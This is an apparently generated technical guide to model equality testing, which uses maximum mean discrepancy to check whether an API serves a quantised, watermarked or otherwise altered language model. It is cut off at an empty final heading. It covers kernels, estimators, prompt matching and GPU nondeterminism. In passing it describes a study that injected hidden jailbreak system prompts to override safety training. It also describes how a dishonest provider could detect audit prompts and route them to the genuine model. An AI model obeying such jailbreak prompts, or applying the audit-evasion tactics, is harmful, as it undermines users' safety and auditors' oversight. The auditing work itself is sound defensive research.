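# Testing whether a language model has been quantised or watermarked, using maximum mean discrepancy

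## What the audit compares and why the text alone can reveal a change

Many people use large language models through an API, which lets a program send a prompt to a provider's computers and get text back. The provider is often not the company that made the model. For example, Meta publishes the weights (the learned numbers) of its Llama models, and in the summer of 2024 at least nine companies, including Amazon and Microsoft, sold access to copies running on their own machines. Their customers expect the model that Meta released, but see only the text that comes back.

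Model equality testing is a statistical way to check whether a language model served through an API has been changed, for example by quantisation or watermarking. An auditor sends prompts to the API and to a trusted copy of the model, usually the published weights on the auditor's own hardware, and tests whether the two sets of text could plausibly have come from the same source. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) named the method and stated it formally in *Model Equality Testing*, which they presented in 2025 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. The text a model returns for a prompt is called a completion, and one model as served by one provider is called an endpoint.

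### A model as a probability distribution

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Llama-3's vocabulary has 128,256 tokens. Given the text so far, the model computes a score, or logit, for every token, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates this with a vocabulary of four words. After "So long and thanks for", the model in the example gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The software picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text.

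The probability of a whole completion is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it. If "all" has probability 0.44 and "the" has probability 0.77 after "all", the continuation "all the" has probability 0.44 × 0.77 ≈ 0.34. The model therefore assigns a probability P(y | x) to every possible completion y of a prompt x, and each request returns one completion drawn from that distribution.

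The distribution also depends on how the software picks each token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities. Before computing those probabilities with softmax, the software divides every logit by a setting called the temperature. A temperature of 1 changes nothing. In the four-word example, lowering it to 0.5 raises "all" from 0.44 to 0.59 and drops "that" to 0.02. At 0.1, "all" reaches 0.95, which is close to greedy decoding, and at 10 the four words are nearly equally likely. Two copies of the same weights therefore produce different distributions at different temperatures, and an audit that overlooks this will find a difference that has nothing to do with the weights.

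### Quantisation and watermarking

Quantisation means storing a model's numbers, or computing with them, in fewer bits, which rounds them more coarsely. Developers usually release weights in 16-bit formats (fp16 or bf16), and auditors sometimes run them at 32 bits (fp32); int8 and fp8 use 8 bits, and nf4 uses 4. Quantisation saves a lot of memory: according to *Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack* (2026), the weights of Llama-3.1 70B take up 140 GB in bf16 and need at least two 80 GB GPUs, while at 4 bits they take up 35 GB and fit on one. Speed is a less dependable reason to quantise. Kadvani, Faujdar and Tallam (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Until It Isn't*, collected public timings for mid-size open models and found that 4-bit weights made one model 2.12 times as fast when it served a single request, but another only 1.02 times as fast when the GPU handled 256 requests together.

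*Token Arena* (2026), a benchmark of endpoints, notes that some providers disclose that a model has been altered in the product's name, with labels such as Turbo, FP8 or Fast. Others sell the altered version under the model's plain name. When Gao and colleagues looked at nine providers in 2024, only two disclosed any optimisation that changes the distribution of the output. Providers may also have motives other than profit on every request. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) notes that a provider under heavy load may reroute traffic to whichever variant has room.

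A watermark is a hidden statistical signal in the text. The provider's software adjusts the choice of words according to a secret key, and anyone who holds the key can later test whether a passage carries the pattern. Several large developers have announced watermarks. Anthropic said in August 2026 that future Claude models would carry one, which *LLM watermarks will be everywhere soon. Here’s what you need to know* (Bergmann, 2026) describes as imperceptible tweaks to how Claude chooses words. OpenAI followed in October with a plan for ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU, where the AI Act requires providers to make generated text identifiable by machine (Sharma, 2026, *ChatGPT users, your AI-written text will soon carry a hidden watermark*). A company that hosts somebody else's open weights could add a watermark without announcing it, to recognise text from its own platform later. It would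 have some reason to keep the watermark secret. *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In* (Southern, 2026) reports that OpenAI's own tests show editing can weaken its watermark, and users who do not know about a watermark will not try to edit it out.

Quantisation rounds a model's weights, and watermarking nudges its choice of words. Both shift the probabilities of tokens, and therefore of completions, so over many requests some wordings appear more often than they would under the original model. An auditor who has only the text can detect the change only through these differences in frequency, because a single completion may show no sign of it. For example, a sentence with a probability of 0.003 under the original model and 0.004 under the altered one could come from either.

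### The two-sample test

Deciding whether two samples come from the same distribution is an old problem in statistics, and the four-word model can show how a test works. Suppose the auditor asks the trusted copy and the endpoint for the next word 100 times each, and gets "all" 44 times from the copy and 59 times from the endpoint. Chance alone produces some gap, so the auditor has to decide whether a gap of 15 is more than chance would explain.

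The null hypothesis is that both samples come from the same distribution. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one the auditor got. If both sides gave "all" with probability 0.44, a gap of 15 or more in either direction would occur with probability about 0.04, which is the p-value here. Before looking at the data, the auditor fixes a significance level, the highest false positive rate they will accept, where a false positive means rejecting an endpoint that serves exactly the right distribution. The auditor rejects the null hypothesis when the p-value falls below this level. At a level of 0.05, the test rejects a correct endpoint at most one time in twenty. Gao and colleagues used 0.05 in their simulations and a stricter 0.01 in their audit of commercial endpoints.

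Power is the probability that the test rejects when the two distributions differ in some stated way. If the endpoint's true probability for "all" is 0.59, the test above, at a level of 0.05, detects the difference only a little more than half the time with 100 draws a side, and about 99 per cent of the time with 400. A test can easily meet its significance level and still have little power. For example, a test that ignored the data and rejected one endpoint in twenty at random would have a false positive rate of 0.05, but it would also detect a real difference only 5 per cent of the time.

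### The formal statement

To turn this into an audit, Gao and colleagues have the auditor choose a prompt distribution π, which is a set of m prompts with a weight for each, and a maximum completion length of L tokens. The reference distribution P is the distribution of completions from the trusted model, and the endpoint distribution Q is the distribution the API actually returns. Both sides use the same vocabulary and the same decoding settings. The auditor then collects N prompt-completion pairs from each side, each time drawing a prompt x from π and a completion y from P(· | x) or from Q(· | x), and tests

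H₀: π(x) P(y | x) = π(x) Q(y | x) for every prompt x and completion y

against

H₁: π(x) P(y | x) ≠ π(x) Q(y | x) for at least one x and y.

Since π is the same on both sides and positive for every chosen prompt, the null hypothesis is equivalent to P(y | x) = Q(y | x) on those prompts only. N is the total number of pairs from one side, across all prompts. The main simulations use m = 25, L = 50 and a temperature of 1. The prompts are short Wikipedia snippets in five languages, which the model has to continue. The smallest N is 250, which gives an average of ten completions per prompt.

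These hypotheses are not specific to quantisation or watermarking. Anything that moves Q away from P on the chosen prompts makes H₀ false, including fine-tuning, a wrong temperature or a different model. An auditor can also test for drift over time by taking P from the same API a month earlier. *DiFR* (2025), a later paper on verifying inference, observes that the test needs only samples from the two sides, so it works on an API that returns neither logits nor any other internals. Cai and colleagues adopt the same null hypothesis, which they label "Honest Provider", and *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the test to "shadow" APIs that resell access to models such as GPT-5.

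### Why not a benchmark score?

When Gao and colleagues wrote, the usual alternative was for an outside auditor to track an API's accuracy on multiple-choice or short-answer benchmarks, typically with greedy decoding. They object that greedy decoding checks only the top token at each step. If an altered model gave "all" 0.40 and "the" 0.37 where the original gave 0.44 and 0.33, greedy decoding would return "all" from both, while a user who samples would get a different mix of text. They also object that short answers cover a small share of the contexts in which people use a model, since code, dialogue and summaries run to hundreds of tokens. A benchmark also needs an automatic way to mark the answers, which a user's own task may not have.

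Benchmark scores can miss milder changes to a model. In the audit of commercial endpoints, Llama-3.1 8B as served by the company Fireworks scored 0.68 on 20 problems from HumanEval, a set of programming exercises, while the fp32 reference scored 0.67. Yet the equality test on the same prompts rejected the endpoint every time. A local fp16 copy, which Gao and colleagues accept as a legitimate way to serve the model, scored only 0.39. An auditor who trusted the scores would therefore have passed the endpoint with the different distribution and accused a provider that served plain fp16. Twenty problems are a small sample for any score, though, and the benchmark did catch the nf4 copy, which had broken down and scored 0.00.

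Quantisation is also hard to detect with larger benchmarks. Cai and colleagues measured Llama-3 70B at 78.17 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and its fp8 version at 77.84. On the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, Qwen2-72B scored 86.83 and its fp8 version 86.85. Kadvani and colleagues calculated how much of such a difference is noise. On the full HumanEval, which has 164 problems, one standard error of a single run is about 3.9 points, and the published differences between quantised models and their originals range from −3.05 to +6.10 points, or from five problems lost to ten gained. MMLU has 14,042 questions and a standard error below 0.4 points, which is small enough to detect the larger of the losses they list for 4-bit weights (0.43 to 1.43 points). But an auditor would have to pay to run all those questions, and because they are public, a dishonest provider could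 recognise them and send only those to the genuine model, as Cai and colleagues describe.

Checking whether an API's greedy-decoded output exactly matches a local copy's needs no statistics, but it is unreliable because the outputs can differ even when the model is unchanged. In principle, the same model with the same context should always produce the same string under greedy decoding. But when Cai and colleagues ran 100 chat prompts through various APIs serving Llama-3 8B and Gemma-2 9B, with greedy decoding, the outputs never matched their local ones exactly. They attributed this to GPU arithmetic that is not perfectly repeatable and to differences between the providers' software.

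### Why counting identical completions fails

There are too many possible completions for the auditor to test the null hypothesis directly by counting how often each one appears on each side and comparing the counts, as was done with the word "all" above. With 25 prompts, a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens and 50 positions, there are 25 × 128,000⁵⁰ possible outcomes. Gao and colleagues put this at about 5 × 10²⁵⁶, though the product is nearer 5.7 × 10²⁵⁶.

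Almost all of these are gibberish that no working model would produce, and at most positions only a few tokens are at all likely. But even if the model had just two equally likely tokens at each of the 50 positions, there would be 2⁵⁰ possible completions per prompt, about 10¹⁵, and ten samples would almost certainly all be different. The auditor would end up with 500 distinct strings, each seen once, whether or not the provider had changed the model.

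In simulations, Gao and colleagues tried a test that gives two completions a similarity of one if they are identical and zero otherwise. On the mixed-language Wikipedia prompts, with 250 completions a side, its power against watermarked, nf4 and int8 versions was between 0.04 and 0.05, no better than rejecting one endpoint in twenty at random. On HumanEval, a more constrained task, its power was 0.77 against nf4 and 0.46 against the watermark, but only 0.16 against int8. So exact matching can work when completions repeat often enough, but open-ended completions mostly don't.

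The audit can still work because two completions that differ as wholes can have many tokens in common. A test that counted the positions at which two completions have the same token had a power of 0.79 to 1.00 on the same Wikipedia prompts, with the same number of samples. Gao and colleagues build that count into the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which measures the distance between two distributions. An auditor can estimate the MMD from samples.

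## Choosing the reference and collecting comparable samples

The equality test reacts to any difference between the two sets of completions, so it can reject an endpoint that serves the right model if the auditor formats the prompt differently or trims the text on one side only. Before computing any statistic, the auditor has to choose a reference and remove every difference they can find in how the two sets are collected and processed.

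### Where the reference comes from

The auditor can sample the reference distribution P from published weights run on their own hardware, from the same endpoint at an earlier date, or from another provider.

Published weights are the most direct evidence of what the developer released. An auditor who runs them locally controls the software and can draw as many completions as their hardware allows. Gao and colleagues drew 15,000 per prompt from their fp32 copies. They ran Llama models of up to 70 billion parameters locally, but Llama-3.1 405B is too large for most users to run. For that model, the researchers sampled four providers and measured how far apart their output distributions were.

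Using an earlier sample from the same endpoint as the reference requires no access to the weights, so it also works for closed models. But it can reveal only changes made since that sample was taken. If the provider had already quantised the model, both samples come from the quantised model and the test cannot detect the quantisation. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) used this kind of reference in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*. They queried 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and compared neighbouring windows of 24 responses, using the log probabilities that some APIs return with the text. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them on open-weight models, but no provider confirmed any of them. When they asked providers about some earlier cases, Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, and xAI and Fireworks did not reply.

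Another provider can serve as the reference if the auditor has reason to trust it. For a closed model that a cloud company resells, the developer's own API is the obvious choice. If the two endpoints differ, the auditor cannot tell from the test which one has departed from the original. If both providers quantised the model in the same way, the test will find no difference. For closed models, the auditor has only these last two options, and neither allows a comparison with the weights.

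### What counts as full precision

In their simulations, Gao and colleagues used fp32 copies as the reference. When they audited commercial endpoints, they accepted either fp32 or fp16 as faithful and rejected an endpoint only if it differed from both. Storing the released 16-bit weights in 32 bits makes the arithmetic more exact, but it doubles the memory and adds no information. An auditor who insisted on fp32 would therefore flag providers for following normal practice. The gap between their HumanEval scores suggests that the two precisions behave differently. But the test that counts matching tokens has much less power against fp16 than against int8, nf4 or a watermark, so it will often miss that difference.

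Choosing a reference is harder for many newer models because the developer's own release is already in 8 or 4 bits. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 in fp8 and published only fp8 weights, with a script that converts them to bf16. In its *DeepSeek-V3* guide, NVIDIA makes a bf16 copy by running that script on the downloaded fp8 files. The copy is larger but contains no more detail than the fp8 weights. A provider that serves DeepSeek-V3 in fp8 is therefore serving the model as released, and an auditor would be wrong to treat the bf16 copy as an unquantised original.

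OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer contains 128 subnetworks, or experts, and uses only four of them for any one token. The experts hold more than 90 per cent of the model's parameters. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company post-trained the model with the expert weights in MXFP4, a format that takes 4.25 bits per weight. Post-training is the later stage of training, which teaches a model to reason and use tools. OpenAI published the 4-bit weights, so those are the reference.

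A label such as "4-bit" also describes only part of a model. *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026) lists what several developers left in higher precision. OpenAI did not convert gpt-oss-120b's attention layers, embeddings, output layer or the router that picks the experts. Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 Thinking with most of its experts in 4-bit integers and kept those same parts, along with some others, in bf16. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training with the experts in 4 bits, and most of the other parameters are in fp8. If a provider also rounded gpt-oss-120b's attention layers to 4 bits, it would have altered the model but could still advertise it as 4-bit, the same label as the original.

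Conversely, a provider can change the format of the weights without changing their values. *VR-SparseQuant* (2026) recoded the expert weights of gpt-oss-20b from MXFP4 into a different 4-bit format, and every weight kept its value. Converting weights from NVFP4, another 4-bit format, introduced some additional rounding error. The auditor should therefore ask which values the provider computes with, because the number of bits does not determine them.

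Those values include the activations, which are the intermediate results a model computes as it processes text. *K2-Horizon* (2026) compares three versions of a 375-billion-parameter model that have the same 4-bit weights and differ only in the precision of the activations. Relative to the bf16 model, the average score on three benchmarks fell by 0.74 points with 4-bit activations and by 0.07 with 8-bit ones, and rose by 0.75 with 16-bit ones. The report attributes the loss to rounding the activations. But rounding the weights is unlikely to have improved the model by 0.75 points, so noise alone could probably produce a loss of 0.74. An equality test might still tell the three versions apart. The developer released this model in bf16, fp8 and NVFP4, so one name covers at least three official distributions. The auditor has to say which one the provider promised, or accept any of them, as Gao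 and colleagues did with fp32 and fp16.

### Matching the decoding settings and the prompt

Both sets of samples need the same temperature, maximum length and truncation rule, if any. Top-k sampling draws only from the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling draws only from the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Gao and colleagues used no truncation, and they raised the maximum length to 250 tokens for two prompt sets other than Wikipedia. They set the temperature explicitly instead of relying on each provider's default. This matters because a wrong temperature is among the easiest differences for the test to detect.

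In March 2025, Cai and colleagues compared eleven providers and found that OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and DeepSeek let users set only some of the decoding parameters. If a provider fixes a setting without disclosing it, samples from a local copy of the model may never match the API's. Using an earlier sample from the same endpoint as the reference avoids this problem, as long as the provider has not changed the setting since.

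The prompt is harder to match, because the model receives more text than the user types. Server software wraps the message in a chat template, which adds markers between conversation turns. It may also add a system prompt, a set of standing instructions placed before the message. Two copies of the same weights therefore receive different prompts if their templates differ, even when the user types the same message.

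Gao and colleagues ran into this with Llama-3.1. They collected some of their samples with Hugging Face's Transformers library, whose default template for Llama-3.1 inserts the current date. To check that their prompts matched the providers', they counted the tokens in each prompt after applying the template and compared this with the count that the APIs returned. The counts agreed for the other models, but not for Llama-3.1. The older Llama-3 template gave the right count, so they used it for their local copies of Llama-3.1. Equal counts don't prove that the text is the same, since differently worded templates can have the same length, but the check takes little effort and caught a real mismatch here. It has to be repeated for each audit. By October 2024, a couple of months after Gao and colleagues collected their samples, Together AI had switched to the template with the date, so anyone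 who reused the earlier settings would have sent different prompts to the local model and the API.

Reasoning models have one more setting to match. For gpt-oss, a line in the system prompt sets the reasoning level to low, medium or high, and the model writes more reasoning at the higher levels. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, OpenAI measured gpt-oss-120b at 56.3 per cent on low and 95.8 per cent on high, with the same weights and without tools. An auditor who ran the local copy on high and left the API at a default of medium would be comparing two very different distributions.

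A provider may also add a system prompt without disclosing it. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, simulated a hostile case by giving Mistral 7B and Gemma-2 9B hidden prompts designed to override their safety training. They varied the share of requests that received these prompts. Averaged over all shares from 0 to 100 per cent, the MMD test's power was between 0.75 and 0.82. A harmless instruction, such as one to be brief, might be harder to detect than these jailbreaks, but it would still make the null hypothesis false. The auditor should therefore send the same explicit system prompt to both sides where the API permits it, although the provider may still put its own prompt in front.

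### Comparing tokens or characters

The auditor can compare completions from local copies token by token. Commercial APIs, however, often return only the finished text, and two models with different tokenizers split the same text in different places. In both cases, Gao and colleagues converted the local tokens to text, dropped the special tokens and compared the results character by character. A 50-token completion then becomes a string of up to about 1,000 characters, drawn from an alphabet of 155,063, and the test loses some power.

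Comparing characters also picks up differences in how each side's software formats its output, so the auditor has to process both samples the same way. This includes how they treat special tokens, leading and trailing spaces, and completions that stop early. With a reasoning model, they also have to decide whether to include the reasoning or compare only the final answers. If the API returns only the answer, they must remove the reasoning from the local completions.

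### Choosing the prompts and spreading out the queries

The result holds only for the chosen prompts, so they should resemble the task that the auditor cares about. Changing the prompts can change the result. Fireworks' Llama-3.1 8B failed on HumanEval and on UltraChat (a set of ordinary instructions and questions) but passed on the Wikipedia prompts. Across the whole audit, HumanEval and UltraChat produced more failures than Wikipedia did. Gao and colleagues suggest that tasks which depend more on knowledge may be more sensitive to changes such as quantisation, but they did not test this.

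The MMD test needs several completions of each prompt, but few customers send the same question ten times. Zhu and colleagues point out that a dishonest provider could recognise the repetition and send those requests to the genuine model. Repeated prompts can also distort the results when the provider is honest. Fireworks, for example, disclosed that it used semantic caching, which stores answers and reuses them for similar prompts. If a cache returns one stored answer several times, the completions are no longer independent draws from the model, and the model's output will seem less varied than it is.

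If a provider changes the model while the auditor is collecting the sample, the sample will be a mixture of two distributions. Gao and colleagues requested one completion at a time and aimed to finish sampling each endpoint within 24 hours. Rate limits and failed requests often prevented this. Their Wikipedia sample for Llama-3.1 8B on Groq, for example, came from three separate periods in August 2024.

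Samples collected within a few minutes would reflect only one level of traffic, and perhaps only one machine. If the provider moves requests to a cheaper variant at busy times, as Cai and colleagues suspect some might, an auditor who queries only at night will miss it. Spreading the requests over one full day is a reasonable compromise. Shuffling the prompts is also sensible, so that the samples for any one prompt don't all come from the same hour.

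### How an honest endpoint can fail

Even a careful auditor can reject an endpoint that runs the right model. When Zhu and colleagues compared Mistral 7B on Hugging Face's own inference service with a local copy, the MMD test rejected equality in every trial. This happened because the local completions began with a space, which the service's software always removed.

One missing space has this effect because the test compares characters position by position. Suppose both sides return "The cat", but one has a space in front. The first position then pairs a space with "T", the second pairs "T" with "h", and so on, so the two strings do not match at any position even though the words are the same. When Zhu and colleagues restored the space, the test's rejection rate fell to 0.211. Their own rank-based test, which scores each completion as a whole, had a rejection rate of only 0.188 before the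 repair. An auditor can catch this kind of fault by printing a few raw completions from each side, with the spaces visible, before running the test.

Hardware has a smaller effect but is harder to control for. Zhu and colleagues also ran the same models on two types of Nvidia GPU, the A6000 and the A100, and compared the outputs at a significance level of 0.05. The MMD test rejected in 0.142 of trials for Llama-3.2 3B, 0.138 for Mistral 7B and 0.084 for Gemma-2 9B. With 500 trials per comparison, a true rate of 0.05 would seldom produce a result above 0.07. When Gao and colleagues compared fp32 models with themselves, in a somewhat different setup, they got rates of 0.04 to 0.07. At a rate of 0.142, an auditor who tested each provider once would wrongly accuse about one honest provider in seven.

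These rejections may not be errors. If the two GPUs produce slightly different distributions, the null hypothesis is false and the test correctly rejects it. But it would be wrong to conclude from this that somebody had altered the model.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) explains how identical weights can give different outputs. A GPU computes each number in the model by adding up many products, rounding as it goes, so the order of the additions affects the result. In an extreme case, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0 because rounding removes the 0.1, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1.

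Thinking Machines repeated the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on one GPU and got an identical result every time. This is evidence against many engineers' explanation that the variation comes from the unpredictable order in which a GPU's parallel processes finish. Thinking Machines traces most of the variation to batch size, the number of requests that the server processes together. The software divides up the additions differently for small and large batches, to keep the whole GPU busy. Batch size depends on how many other customers are sending requests at that moment, which no single customer can see or control. A different GPU or software version can also change the order of the additions.

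To measure the effect, they asked a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, with greedy decoding and 1,000 tokens per answer. They got 80 different answers, which all matched for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 answers gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When they replaced the GPU routines with ones that add in the same order at every batch size, all 1,000 answers were the same. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, this change raised the time for 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 42, so most providers have a reason not to make it. However, *DeepSeek-V4* describes similar routines, which DeepSeek built to get identical results in training and in use.

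This helps explain why Cai and colleagues' local greedy outputs never matched those of the APIs. Under greedy decoding, a tiny rounding difference can reverse the order of two nearly equal tokens, and everything after that point may diverge. Sampling is less sensitive to rounding, because the same difference changes each token's probability only slightly. Chauvin and colleagues judge that at temperatures above zero, the randomness of sampling far outweighs these effects. Given this, the rates that Zhu and colleagues measured are surprisingly high. They sampled at temperature 0.5, which doubles any difference between logits and may partly explain the high rates, but their experiment does not isolate the cause.

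Cai and colleagues argue that auditors cannot fully trust this kind of test, because differences between providers' software can produce false results even for a reputable company such as Together AI. The audit by Gao and colleagues gives some reason for more confidence. Azure, Deepinfra and Together each passed for all eight combinations of model and prompt set, although their machines and software presumably differed from the local ones. Some of those passes may be due to the test's lower power on characters, and some to a lenient rule. Gao and colleagues repeated each test on ten samples and failed an endpoint only if at least half of the tests rejected the null hypothesis. Zhu and colleagues also treat only rejection rates above 0.5 as significant. By that standard, the two GPU types count as equivalent, and so does Hugging Face's Mistral endpoint once the missing space is restored.

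An auditor with two types of GPU can measure this background rate by running the trusted copy on both and testing the two sets of outputs against each other, using the same prompts and sample sizes as in the audit. If that test rejects in 14 per cent of trials, a rejection rate of 20 per cent for the endpoint is weak evidence that the provider has changed anything.

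## Computing the discrepancy and choosing the kernel

Once the auditor has two comparable sets of completions, they compute the squared MMD, which is large when the underlying distributions differ and close to zero when they do not. It measures the squared distance between the average features of the two distributions, where a feature is anything about a completion that can be expressed as a number. The auditor specifies the features implicitly by choosing a kernel, a function that scores how similar two completions are. This choice largely determines which changes the audit can detect and how many samples it needs.

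### From average features to pairs of completions

Let φ(y) be the list of features of a completion y. The shortest list has one entry, which could be 1 if a HumanEval program passes its tests and 0 if it fails. The average of that feature under the reference distribution P is the trusted model's accuracy, and its average under Q is the endpoint's accuracy. A longer list might have one entry for every word in the vocabulary, equal to 1 if the completion starts with that word and 0 otherwise. Its average is the list of first-word frequencies.

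Write μ(P) for the average of φ(y) when y comes from P, and μ(Q) for the average when y comes from Q. The squared MMD is the squared distance between the two averages:

MMD²(P, Q) = ‖μ(P) − μ(Q)‖²

To compute this directly, the auditor would subtract one list from the other entry by entry, square the differences and add them up. With the pass-or-fail feature, the result is the squared difference in accuracy, so comparing benchmark scores amounts to computing an MMD with a single, very coarse feature. For the Fireworks endpoint that scored 0.68 against the reference's 0.67, that MMD is only 0.0001, even though the text differed enough for the equality test to reject every time.

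*A Kernel Two-Sample Test* (Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2012) defines the MMD as the largest gap between a function's average under P and its average under Q, over all functions in a chosen class. Suppose the class contains every weighted sum of the features whose squared weights add up to at most one. The function with the largest gap puts the most weight on the features whose averages differ most, and its gap is ‖μ(P) − μ(Q)‖. Gretton and colleagues use "MMD" for this distance, while Gao and colleagues use it for its square.

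Many useful feature lists are too long to write out. A list with one entry for every token at every position has about 6.4 million entries for Llama-3 and 50-token completions. The kernel makes it possible to get the same answer without the list. Multiplying out the square gives

‖μ(P) − μ(Q)‖² = μ(P)·μ(P) + μ(Q)·μ(Q) − 2 μ(P)·μ(Q)

where the dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. If y and y′ are two independent draws from P, then μ(P)·μ(P) is the average of φ(y)·φ(y′), because the average of a product of independent quantities is the product of their averages. The kernel is this product of features, k(y, y′) = φ(y)·φ(y′). With w and w′ as two independent draws from Q, the squared MMD becomes

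MMD²(P, Q) = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(w, w′)] − 2 E[k(y, w)]

where E stands for the average. The first two terms are the average similarity of two completions from the same side, and the third is twice the average similarity of completions from opposite sides. If P and Q are the same distribution, all three averages are equal and the total is zero.

### Estimating it from samples

The auditor has only samples, so they replace each average with a sample average. For N completions from each side, the estimator that Gretton and colleagues give is

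(1 / N(N−1)) Σ k(yᵢ, yⱼ) + (1 / N(N−1)) Σ k(wᵢ, wⱼ) − (2 / N²) Σ k(yᵢ, wⱼ)

where the first two sums run over all pairs with i ≠ j and the third over all pairs. If the samples have different sizes, each average uses its own count.

For example, suppose the trusted copy returns "the cat sat", "the cat ran" and "a cat sat", and the endpoint returns the same three sentences with "dog" in place of "cat". The kernel counts the positions where two sentences have the same word. Among the cat sentences, the first matches each of the others at two positions, and the second and third match only at "cat". The mean over the three pairs is 5/3, as it is for the dog sentences.

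There are nine pairs across the two samples. Each cat sentence matches its own dog version at two positions, which gives six matches. The other six pairs give four more, such as the "the" in "the cat sat" and "the dog ran". The mean number of matches per pair is therefore 10/9, and the estimate of the squared MMD is 5/3 + 5/3 − 2 × 10/9 = 10/9.

The estimator leaves out self-pairs, which compare a completion with itself, because every completion is perfectly similar to itself. Including them would raise the mean within each sample from 5/3 to 19/9 and the estimate from 10/9 to 2. It would also make the estimate positive on average for two samples from the same model. Without self-pairs, the estimator is unbiased, meaning its average over many repeated audits equals the true squared MMD.

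An unbiased estimate can be negative, although the quantity it estimates cannot. If both sides had returned the same three cat sentences, the mean similarity would be 5/3 within each sample and 19/9 across them, and the estimate would be −8/9. The auditor can read a negative value as no evidence of a difference. With equal sample sizes and the kernels below, a permutation test gives the same p-value whether or not the estimate includes self-pairs. Shuffling leaves the total similarity of the pooled completions unchanged, so any shuffle that raises one version of the estimate also raises the other.

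An auditor can use the same averages to find which completions are responsible for a large discrepancy. Gretton and colleagues define a witness function, which scores any text by its mean similarity to one sample minus its mean similarity to the other. "The cat sat" has a mean similarity of 7/3 to the cat sentences and 4/3 to the dog sentences, so it scores +1, and "the dog sat" scores −1. If the test rejects, the auditor could sort the completions by this score and read both ends of the list to see what has changed.

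### Several prompts and the scale of the result

An audit uses many prompts, and it makes little sense to compare an answer about French history with a Python function. Gao and colleagues therefore multiply the kernel by an indicator that equals 1 if two completions answer the same prompt and 0 otherwise. This also reduces the number of pairs to compare. Two samples of 250 completions each form about 125,000 pairs, but if each sample has ten completions for each of 25 prompts, only 4,750 pairs share a prompt.

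With this indicator, the squared MMD is a sum over prompts. Two independent draws both use prompt x with probability π(x)², so

MMD² = Σ π(x)² MMD²(x)

where MMD²(x) is the squared MMD between the two sides' completions of prompt x. If all m prompts have the same weight, each π(x)² is 1/m², and the total is the average per-prompt value divided by m. Gao and colleagues write it as the average itself, without the factor of 1/m. For uniform prompts this doesn't affect the test, because the same factor multiplies the observed value and every value that the auditor compares it with.

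Squaring the weights matters more when they are unequal. A prompt with a weight of 0.5 counts 25 times as much as one with a weight of 0.1, although it comes up only five times as often. An auditor who wants each prompt to count in proportion to its weight can compute the per-prompt values separately and average them with the weights π(x).

The discrepancy also depends on the kernel's scale. Counting matches over 1,000 characters can give far larger values than counting them over 50 tokens, and dividing by the length would change the value again. This doesn't affect a single test, but an auditor comparing distances across several providers must use the same prompts, length and scale for all of them.

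In such comparisons, the triangle inequality applies to the MMD but not to its square. Under this inequality, the distance from A to C is at most the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. Gao and colleagues mistakenly state it for the squared MMD. Suppose two providers each have a squared MMD of 0.01 from the reference. Their unsquared MMDs are 0.1, so the MMD between them can be as high as 0.2, which is a squared MMD of 0.04. An auditor who added the squared values would wrongly conclude that the squared MMD between the providers is at most 0.02.

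### Four kernels for text

Gao and colleagues tested four kernels on completions. The table applies each to two pairs of three-word texts, treating every word as a token. In the second pair, an extra word at the start of one text shifts the rest one place to the right.

| Kernel | Similarity of two completions | "the cat sat" and "the cat ran" | "the cat sat" and "so the cat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot | 1 if they are identical, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 |
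| All-substrings | For every run of consecutive tokens, its count in one times its count in the other, added up | 3 | 3 |
| Hamming | Number of positions with the same token | 2 | 0 |
| Levenshtein | e to the power of minus the edit distance | 0.37 | 0.14 |

With the one-hot kernel, the MMD test becomes the exact-match test from the first section. The kernel's feature list has one entry for every possible completion, so the average features are the completions' probabilities, and the squared MMD is the sum of (P(y) − Q(y))² over all completions y.

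The all-substrings kernel ignores position. In both pairs in the table, the shared runs are "the", "cat" and "the cat". A 50-token completion contains 1,275 runs, and the statistic was so slow to compute that Gao and colleagues cut their simulations for this kernel from 100 to 20.

The Hamming kernel counts the positions at which two strings agree, and is named after the Hamming distance, which counts the positions at which they differ. If a completion stops early, the auditor fills the remaining positions with a padding token. Two padded positions also count as a match, so the kernel responds to differences in length as well as wording. Gao and colleagues published a Python package that applies the kernel to ordinary text. It converts each completion into Unicode characters, pads both samples to the same length and estimates the discrepancy.

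The Levenshtein kernel uses edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into another. Changing "the cat sat" to "the cat ran" takes one substitution. Changing "the cat sat" to "so the cat" takes two edits, inserting "so" and deleting "sat". Edit distance is therefore much less sensitive to a shift than the Hamming kernel, which counts no matches in the second pair. The missing space that made Hugging Face's Mistral endpoint fail every time would have changed the edit distance by about one.

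### Universal kernels and the Hamming blind spot

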